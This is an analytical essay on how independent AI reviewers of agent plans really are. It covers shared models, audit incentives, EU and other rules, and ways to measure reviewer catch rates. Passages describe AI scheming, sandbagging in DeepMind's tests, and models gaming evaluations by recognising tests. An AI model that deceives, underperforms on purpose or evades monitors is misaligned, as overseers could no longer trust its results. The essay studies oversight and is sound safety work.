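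The experiment ran for two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

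Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while repeat readings showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. According to Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

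Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported pollution more truthfully under the new one. They had the same training and equipment in both, so a difference in skill can't explain the result. The old system gave them a reason to report inaccurately.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, repeat readings would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the work. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

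An AI reviewer differs from a pollution auditor in at least two ways. A language model has no use for a fee, so the financial pressure falls on whoever sells or configures it. Also, someone can check a pollution auditor fairly well by measuring the plant's emissions again, but no such measurement exists for a plan's risk. The nearest equivalent would be for an outsider to investigate a random sample of approved plans much more thoroughly than the reviewer could.

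Even with more honest auditors, plant operators in the experiment could still avoid review by not filing an audit. In both years, roughly 30% of the plants filed none, whichever system they were under. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, and others risked a penalty.

### What a shared operator does well

There is a serious case for letting one company run both the planner and the reviewer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argues that internal teams know their own systems deeply and that outside assessments can complement internal work but not replace it. Developers have an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible. At the retailer, for example, the storage team may be the only people who know why the access log starts in January.

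Outsiders also need access, and a company may have good reasons to refuse it, such as trade secrets or the security of its systems. Outsiders are slower, too. The National Academies report that, in the US Air Force's experience, the farther a checking team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day can't wait for an outside committee, so someone has to run a reviewer alongside the agent.

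A developer also has its own reasons to avoid accidents, which can drive away customers, bring lawsuits and provoke regulation. But as the storage team's sum shows, a company has less reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. Meanwhile, the gain from finishing early is usually certain and soon. The National Academies warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut independent checks just when they should add to them.

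### What outsiders added to DeepMind's own objections

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows what people outside a company can contribute with little access. It examines a published argument by Google DeepMind that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind claimed that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

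DeepMind published several objections to its own argument and concluded that the argument would still hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues praise this openness, but point out that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

They then looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls, which undermines DeepMind's premise that people under normal supervision can't cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from that premise that an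 AI would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm.

The two accidents are also relevant to the argument from self-interest. Knight Capital's controls failed even though the firm had a strong reason to prevent a loss that would fall on itself. Much of the damage from CrowdStrike's update fell on the people whose computers crashed rather than on CrowdStrike.

Barrett and colleagues made three longer counter-arguments. The first extended DeepMind's own doubts about human supervision, arguing that AI systems can act faster than people can check and that many copies can fail in the same way at once. The second was that DeepMind's tests could not show that the model lacked situational awareness and stealth. The tests of situational awareness were narrow, the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model did badly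 on purpose. The third was that testing a product cannot replace checking the organisation that makes it, and that industries such as aviation and nuclear power require such organisational checks. A developer's own staff may find this third objection the hardest to raise.

All this took six people about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, so they had to supply their own definition of severe harm. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide anything. Some of the gaps they found may therefore exist only in what DeepMind published.

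The review also doesn't show how much of its value came from the reviewers being outside the company. They followed a systematic method from safety engineering, and a separate group inside DeepMind might have found many of the same problems by using it. The outsiders' clearer advantage is that they could publish what they found. But they could do the review only because DeepMind had chosen to release its argument, and they worry that published criticism could discourage other developers from releasing theirs.

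### Anthropic's measurements of itself

Control over evidence matters even more when a company measures itself. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The AI "leads" at the level just below full autonomy, which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

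Anthropic drew the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and says its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work. Anthropic therefore supplied the AI that did the work, the records and the AI that rated the work, and decided what to publish.

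A small bias in the rater could matter. More than 90% of the work was at the "leads" level or the level just below, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. If the rater wrongly moved one in ten of those closely directed tasks up a level, the true share that Claude led would be about 19%, not 26%. But a constant bias of that size could not explain the rise from under 1% in six months. It's also unclear whether the company would benefit from a higher or lower figure, since a high one might impress investors but alarm regulators.

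When the index came out, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, was already studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, at the company's invitation. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though with wide uncertainty. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work. By the standard of the Gujarat experiment, this is far better than an auditor who depends on the client's fees, although Anthropic still chose its reviewer.

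According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, which is useful because readers at least know what they can't check.

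Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the arrangement in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture, and that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can't judge whether his reasons are good without the evidence he withheld. The IEEE definitions wouldn't settle this, because they require reviewers to be free to report to a project's managers, but not necessarily to the public.

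METR had already shown that an outsider with access can add to a company's own risk assessment. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. By November, METR estimated that something like this was happening.

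The same dispute about thresholds arose here as at the retailer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. METR can publish such an opinion, but Anthropic decides how to respond to it.

### An outside firm with the same model

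Anthropic also gave METR free tokens, the units developers use to measure use of their models. METR used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the tokens were for Claude, as seems likely, a mistake Claude tends to make with such data could affect both Anthropic's index and METR's estimate. There is no sign that this happened, and METR's staff also held about fifteen interviews and weighed the evidence themselves.

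The problem would be greater for an outside firm whose review consists mainly of running a model. Suppose the retailer's planner misses 100 dangers. The storage team sends 80 of them to its own reviewer and overrules 40% of the reviewer's objections. An outside firm receives all 100, and its objections are binding under its contract. A reviewer built on the planner's model detects half of the dangers it receives, while an unrelated model with access to the job calendar detects 90%.

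| Who runs the reviewer | Reviewer | Dangers it sees | Dangers it recognises | Dangers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage team | Planner's model | 80 | 40 | 24 |
| Outside firm | Planner's model | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Storage team | Unrelated model with the calendar | 80 | 72 | 43 |
| Outside firm | Unrelated model with the calendar | 100 | 90 | 90 |

With these invented figures, hiring the outside firm doubles the number of dangers stopped, even if the firm uses the planner's model, because the reviewer then sees every proposal and its objections count. The firm still misses the 50 dangers that the model doesn't recognise, even though it acts in good faith and has a binding contract. These misses may also be harder to notice, because two organisations have now approved the same plan.

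The developer also keeps some control. If the outside firm rents the model, the developer can alter it, withdraw it or change the terms of use. A firm that keeps its own copy of an openly released model avoids that dependence, but its reviewer will share the planner's errors if both run on the same model.

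## What laws, standards and company policies mean by "independent"

An outside firm that reviewed the retailer's plans with the planner's own model could still count as independent under most current rules. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this gap is general. They say the rules govern who controls an auditor, but not whether the auditor shares a model with the system it audits or relies on records the audited company could have altered.

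Legislators wrote most of these rules for people who assess a product or a company, not for a program that checks an agent's actions one by one. Such a program is usually part of the product being assessed. But the rules show what lawmakers and companies think independence requires, and an operator that calls its reviewer independent may have taken the word from these rules.

### Two routes under the EU AI Act

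The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that identify people from biometric data or screen job applicants. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the company responsible, called the provider, must show that the system meets these requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, as worded before a 2026 amending law, describes two main procedures for doing this. In the first, called internal control, the provider assesses its own system. In the second, a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products, examines the provider's quality management and technical documents.

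Only providers of biometric systems can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, and only if they have applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Those that haven't must use a notified body. For the other seven areas on the Act's main list, including employment, the article prescribes internal control. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps, in which the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documents and design process. The procedure doesn't require the assessor to be independent, so a company could use the same model in the product and to assess it.

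The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to those seven areas. Before it does, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The body may not offer consultancy that could conflict with its judgement. These rules cover incentives more thoroughly than control, because the provider can generally choose any notified body. The main exception is for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use. Ghanem and Al-Bander put a notified body in the same category as an auditor appointed by a regulator. That seems generous, since the freedom to choose a lenient auditor was part of the problem in Gujarat.

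Article 31 has no rule about which models a notified body may use, and it lets the body use a system it has assessed if it needs that system for its operations. This makes sense for ordinary products, since a lift inspector may work in a building with a lift. On one reading, though, it also lets a body use an AI system to help assess that same system. Another paragraph may rule this out, because it bars the body and its assessors from direct involvement in the use of high-risk systems. But both paragraphs concern the finished system, so a body could avoid using the product and still use its underlying base model to carry out the checks.

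The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it doesn't require logs that reveal tampering. The amending law also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the main list and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The retailer's storage agent would probably fall outside both groups.

### Outside evaluators for the most capable models

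The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers that sign the code must test these models themselves and also have independent outside evaluators test them. An outside evaluator must be a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, and must be free to reach its own conclusions.

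An AI system can't be an independent evaluator under this definition, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person. It can only be a tool that an evaluator uses, and the definition has no explicit condition about tools. An evaluator that rents the developer's model might be operationally dependent on the developer, which could withdraw the service. This reading is uncertain, because the code doesn't explain what operational dependence means. Even if it is right, it would not exclude an evaluator that runs its own copy of an openly released model, although the system under test might be built on the same base model.

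Under the code, evaluators get access, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also get relevant training data and earlier test results, enough computing power and, for most risks, at least 20 business days. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which limits its chances to learn the tests and prepare a later model for them.

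Developers can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when they have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on suitable benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk.

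The second exemption saves scarce evaluators' time, but it creates its own common-cause failure. If the assessment of the reference model missed a danger, a similar model probably has the same danger, and no outsider checks that model because it is similar. The reference model may not have gone through the code's full assessment, because models on the market before the code's publication can also qualify.

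A reviewer that monitors an agent's actions would count as a safety measure under the code. Developers must test how well such measures work, including under attack, and consider how likely that is to change. A reviewer built on the same model as the planner could meet these performance requirements. But the code doesn't require developers to measure how often the reviewer catches problems that the planner missed.

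The code comes closest to dealing with shared models in its reporting rules. For each model, the developer must tell the Commission's AI Office how it uses the model, including for the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The report must also describe the model's architecture, training method and training data, and how these differ from those of the developer's other models. If a developer used one of its models to monitor another, an official could compare the two reports and work out roughly what the models have in common. The code doesn't forbid this or require the developer to estimate how often both models would miss the same danger.

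### A certification standard, a city law and a British toolkit

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, the procedures a company uses to manage its AI. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the standard sets rules for the certifier's impartiality but has none about shared models or who could have altered the evidence. A certificate under the standard is therefore no evidence that the retailer's planner and reviewer make different mistakes.

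New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that the law's definition of an independent auditor also covers only the auditor's relationship to the company. They think a small change in wording could add conditions on models and evidence.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) guides people who design, buy or run AI products. Ghanem and Al-Bander examined its treatment of independence. For some risks, the toolkit recommends tests by outside experts who are "independent from the AI project team", and for others it recommends separate teams to counter groupthink. Its warning about groupthink concerns correlated errors among people, not AI models. Two teams could follow the advice and still miss the same problems because they asked the same model to look for them.

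A project team could then record the risk as treated and lower its score. The toolkit also suggests using model analysis to help estimate how likely a risk is. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an estimate from the same model family as the system under review should count for less than a separate opinion.

Governments often use "independent" to mean only that a third party does the work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes a market of more than 524 companies in 2024 and gives assurance firms a vital role in independent verification. But hundreds of firms may not provide hundreds of independent opinions, because they could use models from the same few developers to run their checks.

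### Auditors who use AI themselves

Financial auditors already use automated tools, and their regulators have begun to respond. A company may prepare its accounts with the same AI that its auditor uses to check them, so auditing is the most obvious place to look for a rule against shared models. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a 2025 review of the six largest UK audit firms by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator. The review found that none of the firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality, and only one had any indicators for this.

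The American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, stresses that people must still supervise what generative AI produces. Regulators in both countries expect a human auditor to remain responsible for the audit opinion. This guards against blind trust in a tool, and a careful auditor might notice an error that two copies of a model share. But the guidance, as Ghanem and Al-Bander describe it, doesn't require auditors to find out whether the client uses the same model they do. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that regulators treat an auditing agent built on the client's model as having no independence from that model in this respect.

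### What developers have promised

Many leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

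The twelve company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had little on independent oversight, even among people. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, because only Anthropic documented a similar position. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions and left it unclear who could veto a release. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's practices could be better than its score suggests. Developers have since revised some of the frameworks.

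Under the EU code, which is more demanding, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, and someone else must assure the board that the company's risk processes are adequate. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared developers with this part of the code. It found that Anthropic required audits of its security programme under one of its stricter security standards and recommended independent validation of its risk assessments. It found no public safety framework for three developers.

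Some of these promises now have legal weight. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers of leading models to publish a framework that also covers models used inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it isn't yet clear what counts as one. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises of independent review vague, because a precise promise would be easier to break and could lead to a fine.

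The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, goes a little further than most laws on how outside assessors should work. It values "methodological independence", which means that assessors choose their own methods, and argues that confidence grows when several parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. This is close to the argument for reviewers whose errors are statistically independent. The Forum also recommends repeating a developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring, which can expose a mistake in how the developer ran them but will reproduce any error in their design. Its report doesn't cover what happens if an assessor uses a member company's model.

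### How far the claim holds

The table sorts the rules by the four channels of dependence. Its entries for ISO/IEC 42006, Local Law 144 and the audit regulators follow Ghanem and Al-Bander's reading.

| Rule or guidance | Training | Evidence | Incentives | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control | No rule on the assessor's model | The provider's own documents | No separation | The provider assesses itself |
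| EU AI Act, notified body | No rule on the body's model | The provider's documents, plus logs that need not reveal tampering | No ties to the provider or its competitors | Independent of the provider, which usually chooses the body |
| EU code, outside evaluators | Developers report the use of models to oversee or evaluate models | Direct access to the model, relevant data and enough time | No financial dependence | Evaluators reach their own conclusions |
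| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | No rule | No rule on tampering | Certifier must be impartial | Certifier must be impartial |
| UK toolkit | Separate teams to counter groupthink, with no condition on models | Logs that need not reveal tampering | Not specified | Testers from outside the project team |
| Local Law 144 | No rule | No rule | Covered by the definition of an auditor | Covered by the definition of an auditor |
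| Audit regulators on AI tools | No rule on shared models | People supervise what the AI produces | Auditors must have no compromising interests | A human auditor is responsible for the opinion |
| Frontier Model Forum | Different methods, with no condition on models | The minimum information necessary | Not specified | Assessors use their own judgement |

Ghanem and Al-Bander are right about the main point, since nothing in the table requires the reviewer to use a different model from the system it reviews. Their claim about evidence is too broad. They don't discuss the EU code, which doesn't require tamper-proof records but does give outsiders much better evidence than a developer's own summary.

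The clearest counterexample on shared tools is IEEE 1012, which requires checkers to first test any tool they share with the developers. The EU code's reporting rule would also give a regulator some information about what two models have in common. Neither rule requires separate models, and lawmakers have good reasons to hesitate before requiring them.

### The case against requiring separate models

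Few companies can build the most capable models, so a strict rule would leave operators with few choices. Suppose six developers make models good enough to review a planner. One of them built the planner, two trained their models on that developer's outputs, and another won't disclose how it trained its models. The rule would exclude these four, leaving two.

The developer of an AI that reviews plans may compete with the developer of the AI that makes them. Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of both the provider it assesses and that provider's competitors. If lawmakers extended that rule from organisations to models, a body assessing an OpenAI product could not use a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It would have to use models from developers that don't compete with OpenAI, and those models might be much weaker.

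Confidentiality is another difficulty, because a reviewer needs to see the plan and the evidence for it, which could mean sending unreleased research or customer records to a rival's servers. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside assessors to receive only the information they need, with training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) protected. An operator could avoid sending anything to a rival by running an openly released model on its own machines, if that model is good enough to review the plan.

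A regulator would also struggle to check whether two models are separate. Developers keep much of their training secret, and they may not know how much text from other companies' models is in the data they collect from the internet. A law could instead require the two models to come from different developers, but it would then accept the Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues found nearly always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and reject a pair of the Codex programs that never failed in the experiment by Ron and colleagues.

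Models also change quickly, so an operator might satisfy the law in March and break it in June because the supplier of its reviewer has moved to a new base model. Under Article 43, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change in advance and documented it. If every new version of a reviewer required a new assessment, operators might keep an outdated reviewer to avoid the paperwork.

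Finally, a strict rule could reduce the amount of review. On the earlier estimates, switching to a reviewer from another model family raises the catch rate from 51% to 55% or from 42% to 59%, depending on the task. Suppose the law regulates reviewers but doesn't require companies to have one, and every company starts with a reviewer from the planner's family. Total catches would fall if more than about 7% of companies dropped review rather than switching, on the first estimate, or more than about 29% on the second.

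### Disclosure as a first step

Most of these objections are weaker against a duty to disclose what the planner and reviewer share. The operator could keep its current reviewer but would have to state which model and version each system uses, who developed each one and whether they are known to share a base model. It would also have to state which records the reviewer reads and who can overrule it. "Unknown" would be an acceptable answer, as long as nobody described the two systems as independent.

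The EU code shows that confidentiality need not prevent this. The AI Office receives each model's report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, while any public version can omit sensitive commercial details and facts that would help an attacker. The code also contains a working test of similarity between models. To claim that a model is as safe as a reference model, a developer must compare the two models' architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and allow a margin for uncertainty. Regulators could use a similar comparison to identify reviewers that are too similar to the planners they review.

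Audit laws could impose the same duty. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. When auditors report their findings, they could also list the models they used, and a registry could record the models each auditor normally uses.

An operator may not know what its suppliers did, and the information it discloses may be wrong or out of date. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safeguards that loaded only part of its rules without warning. They therefore want a record of what was running, not just the names of the components. Disclosure could also lead buyers to take "different developer" as proof of independence, which would give a weak indicator more influence than it has now.

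Even so, it seems better to start with disclosure. Nobody has yet measured how often planners and reviewers with the same base model miss the same dangerous plans, so lawmakers can't know how much a separation rule would help. If operators disclosed their pairings and reported harmful plans that got through, regulators could begin to see which pairings fail together. They could then require separation for irreversible actions or other uses where the records show it would help.

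In a short disclosure, the retailer would state that the planner and the reviewer run on the same model, that both read an access log that begins in January, and that the storage team can overrule any objection. Without knowing how the model was trained, a board member or an insurer could see from this that the approval of a permanent deletion in November needs another check.

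## Measuring and grading a reviewer's independence

An insurer who read that disclosure would know that the planner and the reviewer share a model and a log, but not how often the reviewer catches the planner's mistakes. The direct way to find out is to collect harmful proposals that the planner made in real work, show them to the reviewer as it would normally see them, and count how many it stops. The planner missed the harm in every one of these proposals, so the fraction stopped measures how often the reviewer catches harm that the planner missed.

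The tester should also show the reviewer harmless proposals from the same planner and report how many it blocks. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in records of AI agents working with patient files and had six models judge them. Judges that saw only an agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of runs with an error that left the answer unchanged. Their verdicts were therefore no help in detecting these errors, although a catch rate above 50% might look respectable if reported alone. Ghafouri therefore subtracts the share of correct runs flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged. For these errors, the difference was about zero when judges saw only the answer and about 0.8 when they also saw the agent's actions and the database's replies.

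### How many cases the test needs

For a catch rate near 50%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of harmful proposals. A margin of 10 percentage points requires 96 harmful proposals, and a margin of 5 points requires four times as many. If one in 500 of the retailer's actions is harmful and gets past the planner, finding 96 takes about 48,000 actions with known outcomes. At ten minutes per action, one person would need more than four years to investigate all 48,000.

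Even 96 cases are too few to choose between similar reviewers. Based on estimates from Kohli's panel, a reviewer from the planner's model family catches 51% of the planner's misses, and one from another family catches 55%. Detecting that difference at 5% significance and 80% power would take about 2,400 harmful proposals per reviewer. It would take fewer if both reviewers judged the same proposals.

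The retailer might try to save work by investigating everything the reviewer blocked and only a sample of what it approved. Suppose the 48,000 actions include 96 harmful ones, and the reviewer blocks 48 of these along with 480 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, investigating the 528 blocked actions takes 88 hours, or about two weeks of one person's time. But the other 48 harmful actions are among more than 47,000 approvals. A random sample of 5,000 approvals would contain about five of them, and a count of five is compatible with a total of 15 to 111 harmful approvals. The reviewer's catch rate could then be anywhere from 30% to 76%.

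Someone also has to establish the outcomes without relying on the planner or the reviewer, a condition that Ghanem and Al-Bander take from Toeda. If the retailer had another copy of the same model label the actions, the copy might call 40 of the 96 harmful ones harmless because it overlooks what the reviewer overlooks. The reviewer would then appear to catch 48 of 56, or 86%, when it catches half. The labelling also has to wait until any harm has had time to appear, since anyone who labelled the warranty deletion in November would have called it harmless.

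### Planted flaws

Planting flaws takes much less work than collecting natural mistakes. Ghafouri made 416 faulty runs from 193 correct ones, for instance by multiplying a dose by ten or deleting a required laboratory check. If one action in 500 were harmful, finding 416 natural mistakes would take 208,000 actions. Ghafouri also knew where each planted error was, so nobody had to search for them. Another 60 runs contained harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal, to test whether the judges were reacting to the editing itself.

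However, a planted flaw may be easier to notice than a natural one. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 bugs written by AI models (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%). The false alarm rates were similar, at 22% and 21%. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, such as a plus sign, while an AI model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right.

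Making planted errors resemble natural ones may not solve this. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to notice planted errors in their own step-by-step solutions. For multiplication, the planting program could reproduce at least 95% of the models' natural errors. Yet one model recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors and only 20% of natural ones, and another recognised 94% of planted Sudoku errors and only 8% of natural ones. The natural errors came from a version of the same model without this training. These were toy tasks with no separate reviewer, but the results show that matching the form of natural errors isn't enough, because a model tends to make each error where it finds that error plausible.

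A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a UK AI Security Institute post on a May 2026 report based on 25 expert interviews, warns that leading models increasingly do so and adjust their behaviour. The report itself, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., 2026), calls this evaluation gaming and concludes that it already threatens the validity of some audits of models' behaviour. Experts disagree about how much staged scenarios reveal. The warning concerns models whose own behaviour is being tested, but a reviewer that recognised a planted case could also be stricter than usual, which would inflate its measured catch rate. Mixing a few planted cases into ordinary work would make them harder to recognise.

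Finally, the answer key can be wrong. Mahmud found that 6 of the 120 designs labeled buggy in the original collection worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the apparent misses. Three of them were the only reason most of the models appeared to share a blind spot. Until Mahmud removed the six designs, those models seemed to miss 30 to 50% of the bugs from one code generator.

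A reviewer can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but identified the real defect in only 41%. A planner that received its objections could repair the wrong thing and resubmit the plan.

### A ratio of two miss rates

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem proposes the coincident-failure ratio, which is the reviewer's miss rate on the planner's own flaws divided by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the reviewer is worse at catching the planner's flaws than the planted ones. A reviewer that misses 50% of the planner's flaws and 10% of the planted ones has a ratio of 5.

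The ratio can't replace the catch rate on the planner's flaws, because that rate also depends on the reviewer's miss rate on planted flaws. The catch rate equals 1 minus the product of the ratio and that miss rate. With a ratio of 2, a reviewer that misses 10% of planted flaws catches 80% of the planner's, but one that misses 40% catches only 20%.

Mahmud's results also show a weakness in the ratio. The natural bugs in that comparison came from models in Alibaba's Qwen line and the reviewers came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, so no reviewer shared a developer with the models that wrote the bugs. Dividing 28 misses by 9 still gives a ratio of 3.1, probably because the planted bugs were easier to find. An operator could reduce this problem by replacing the planted flaws with natural mistakes by an unrelated planner on the same tasks. If the reviewer then missed many more of its own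 planner's mistakes than of the other planner's, shared training would be a more likely explanation.

Ghanem recommends reporting the ratio separately for each kind of flaw, with margins of error and results on flawless controls. The operator should measure it again whenever either model changes, and should keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, because anyone who knows them can tune a system to pass. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because it requires so much data. Measuring catch rates for five kinds of flaw to within 10 points would take 480 natural misses, or 240,000 of the retailer's actions, and a supplier might well replace the model before the retailer had collected enough misses.

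As an alternative, Ghanem suggests Goel and colleagues' measure of agreement, adjusted for chance. It doesn't require planting flaws, but both systems must judge the same cases. A planner may miss a danger while planning but recognise it when asked to judge a proposal in a new conversation, so this measure can understate how many planning mistakes the reviewer shares.

Human reviewers need testing too, and Ghanem lists several indicators for them:

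- the share of planted faults they catch without AI help
- the time they spend on a decision compared with the time available for it
- how often they record their own view before seeing the AI's verdict
- how often they overrule the AI compared with how often it is wrong

If an AI reviewer makes the wrong decision in 2% of 5,000 cases and the person supervising it never overrules it, that person has let through all 100 errors.

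### A grade for what can be inspected

An operator choosing a reviewer for a new agent has no record of the agent's mistakes to test the reviewer on. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, first published in September 2026 and since revised, doesn't need one. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 based on who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence.

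| Grade | Control | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model and version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation, paid by the company under review | Different model family, developer and tools | Signed, tamper-evident records with an outside witness |
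| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared learned component, and known model histories | Records from attested software |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved approval needs only one weak point, whether an auditor they control, a blind spot the two systems share, or a log they can edit. So even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets an overall grade of 0 if it runs the same model as the agent it audits and relies on that agent's own account.

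If either system's model history is undisclosed, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1, even if the two systems come from different developers. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a provisional minimum of grade 2 on all three scales for high-risk systems.

### Records that reveal tampering

Tamper-evident records rely on digital fingerprints, which are short strings of characters that a program computes from each record. Changing even one letter of a record produces a different string. The program then combines the strings in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one string represents the whole log. An outside witness keeps a copy of the final string. If the storage team later edits an entry, the log will no longer produce the string the witness holds, and anyone who compares the two will notice.

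This doesn't stop someone from writing a false entry in the first place, but attestation makes that harder. The agent runs in a protected part of a computer chip, and the chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint of the software running there. The auditor compares that fingerprint with the published one for the approved software, and checks that each record carries a signature that only this software could have made. Attestation proves which software made the record, but not that the software behaved correctly. An attacker who breaks the chip's protection can also defeat attestation.

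Even an authentic record may be incomplete. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a verification company, applied the scheme to the company's own register of 3,413 web addresses. He had to exclude 82 because the software might have read only part of the page. The fingerprint of a shortened page is genuine but covers only the part the software read.

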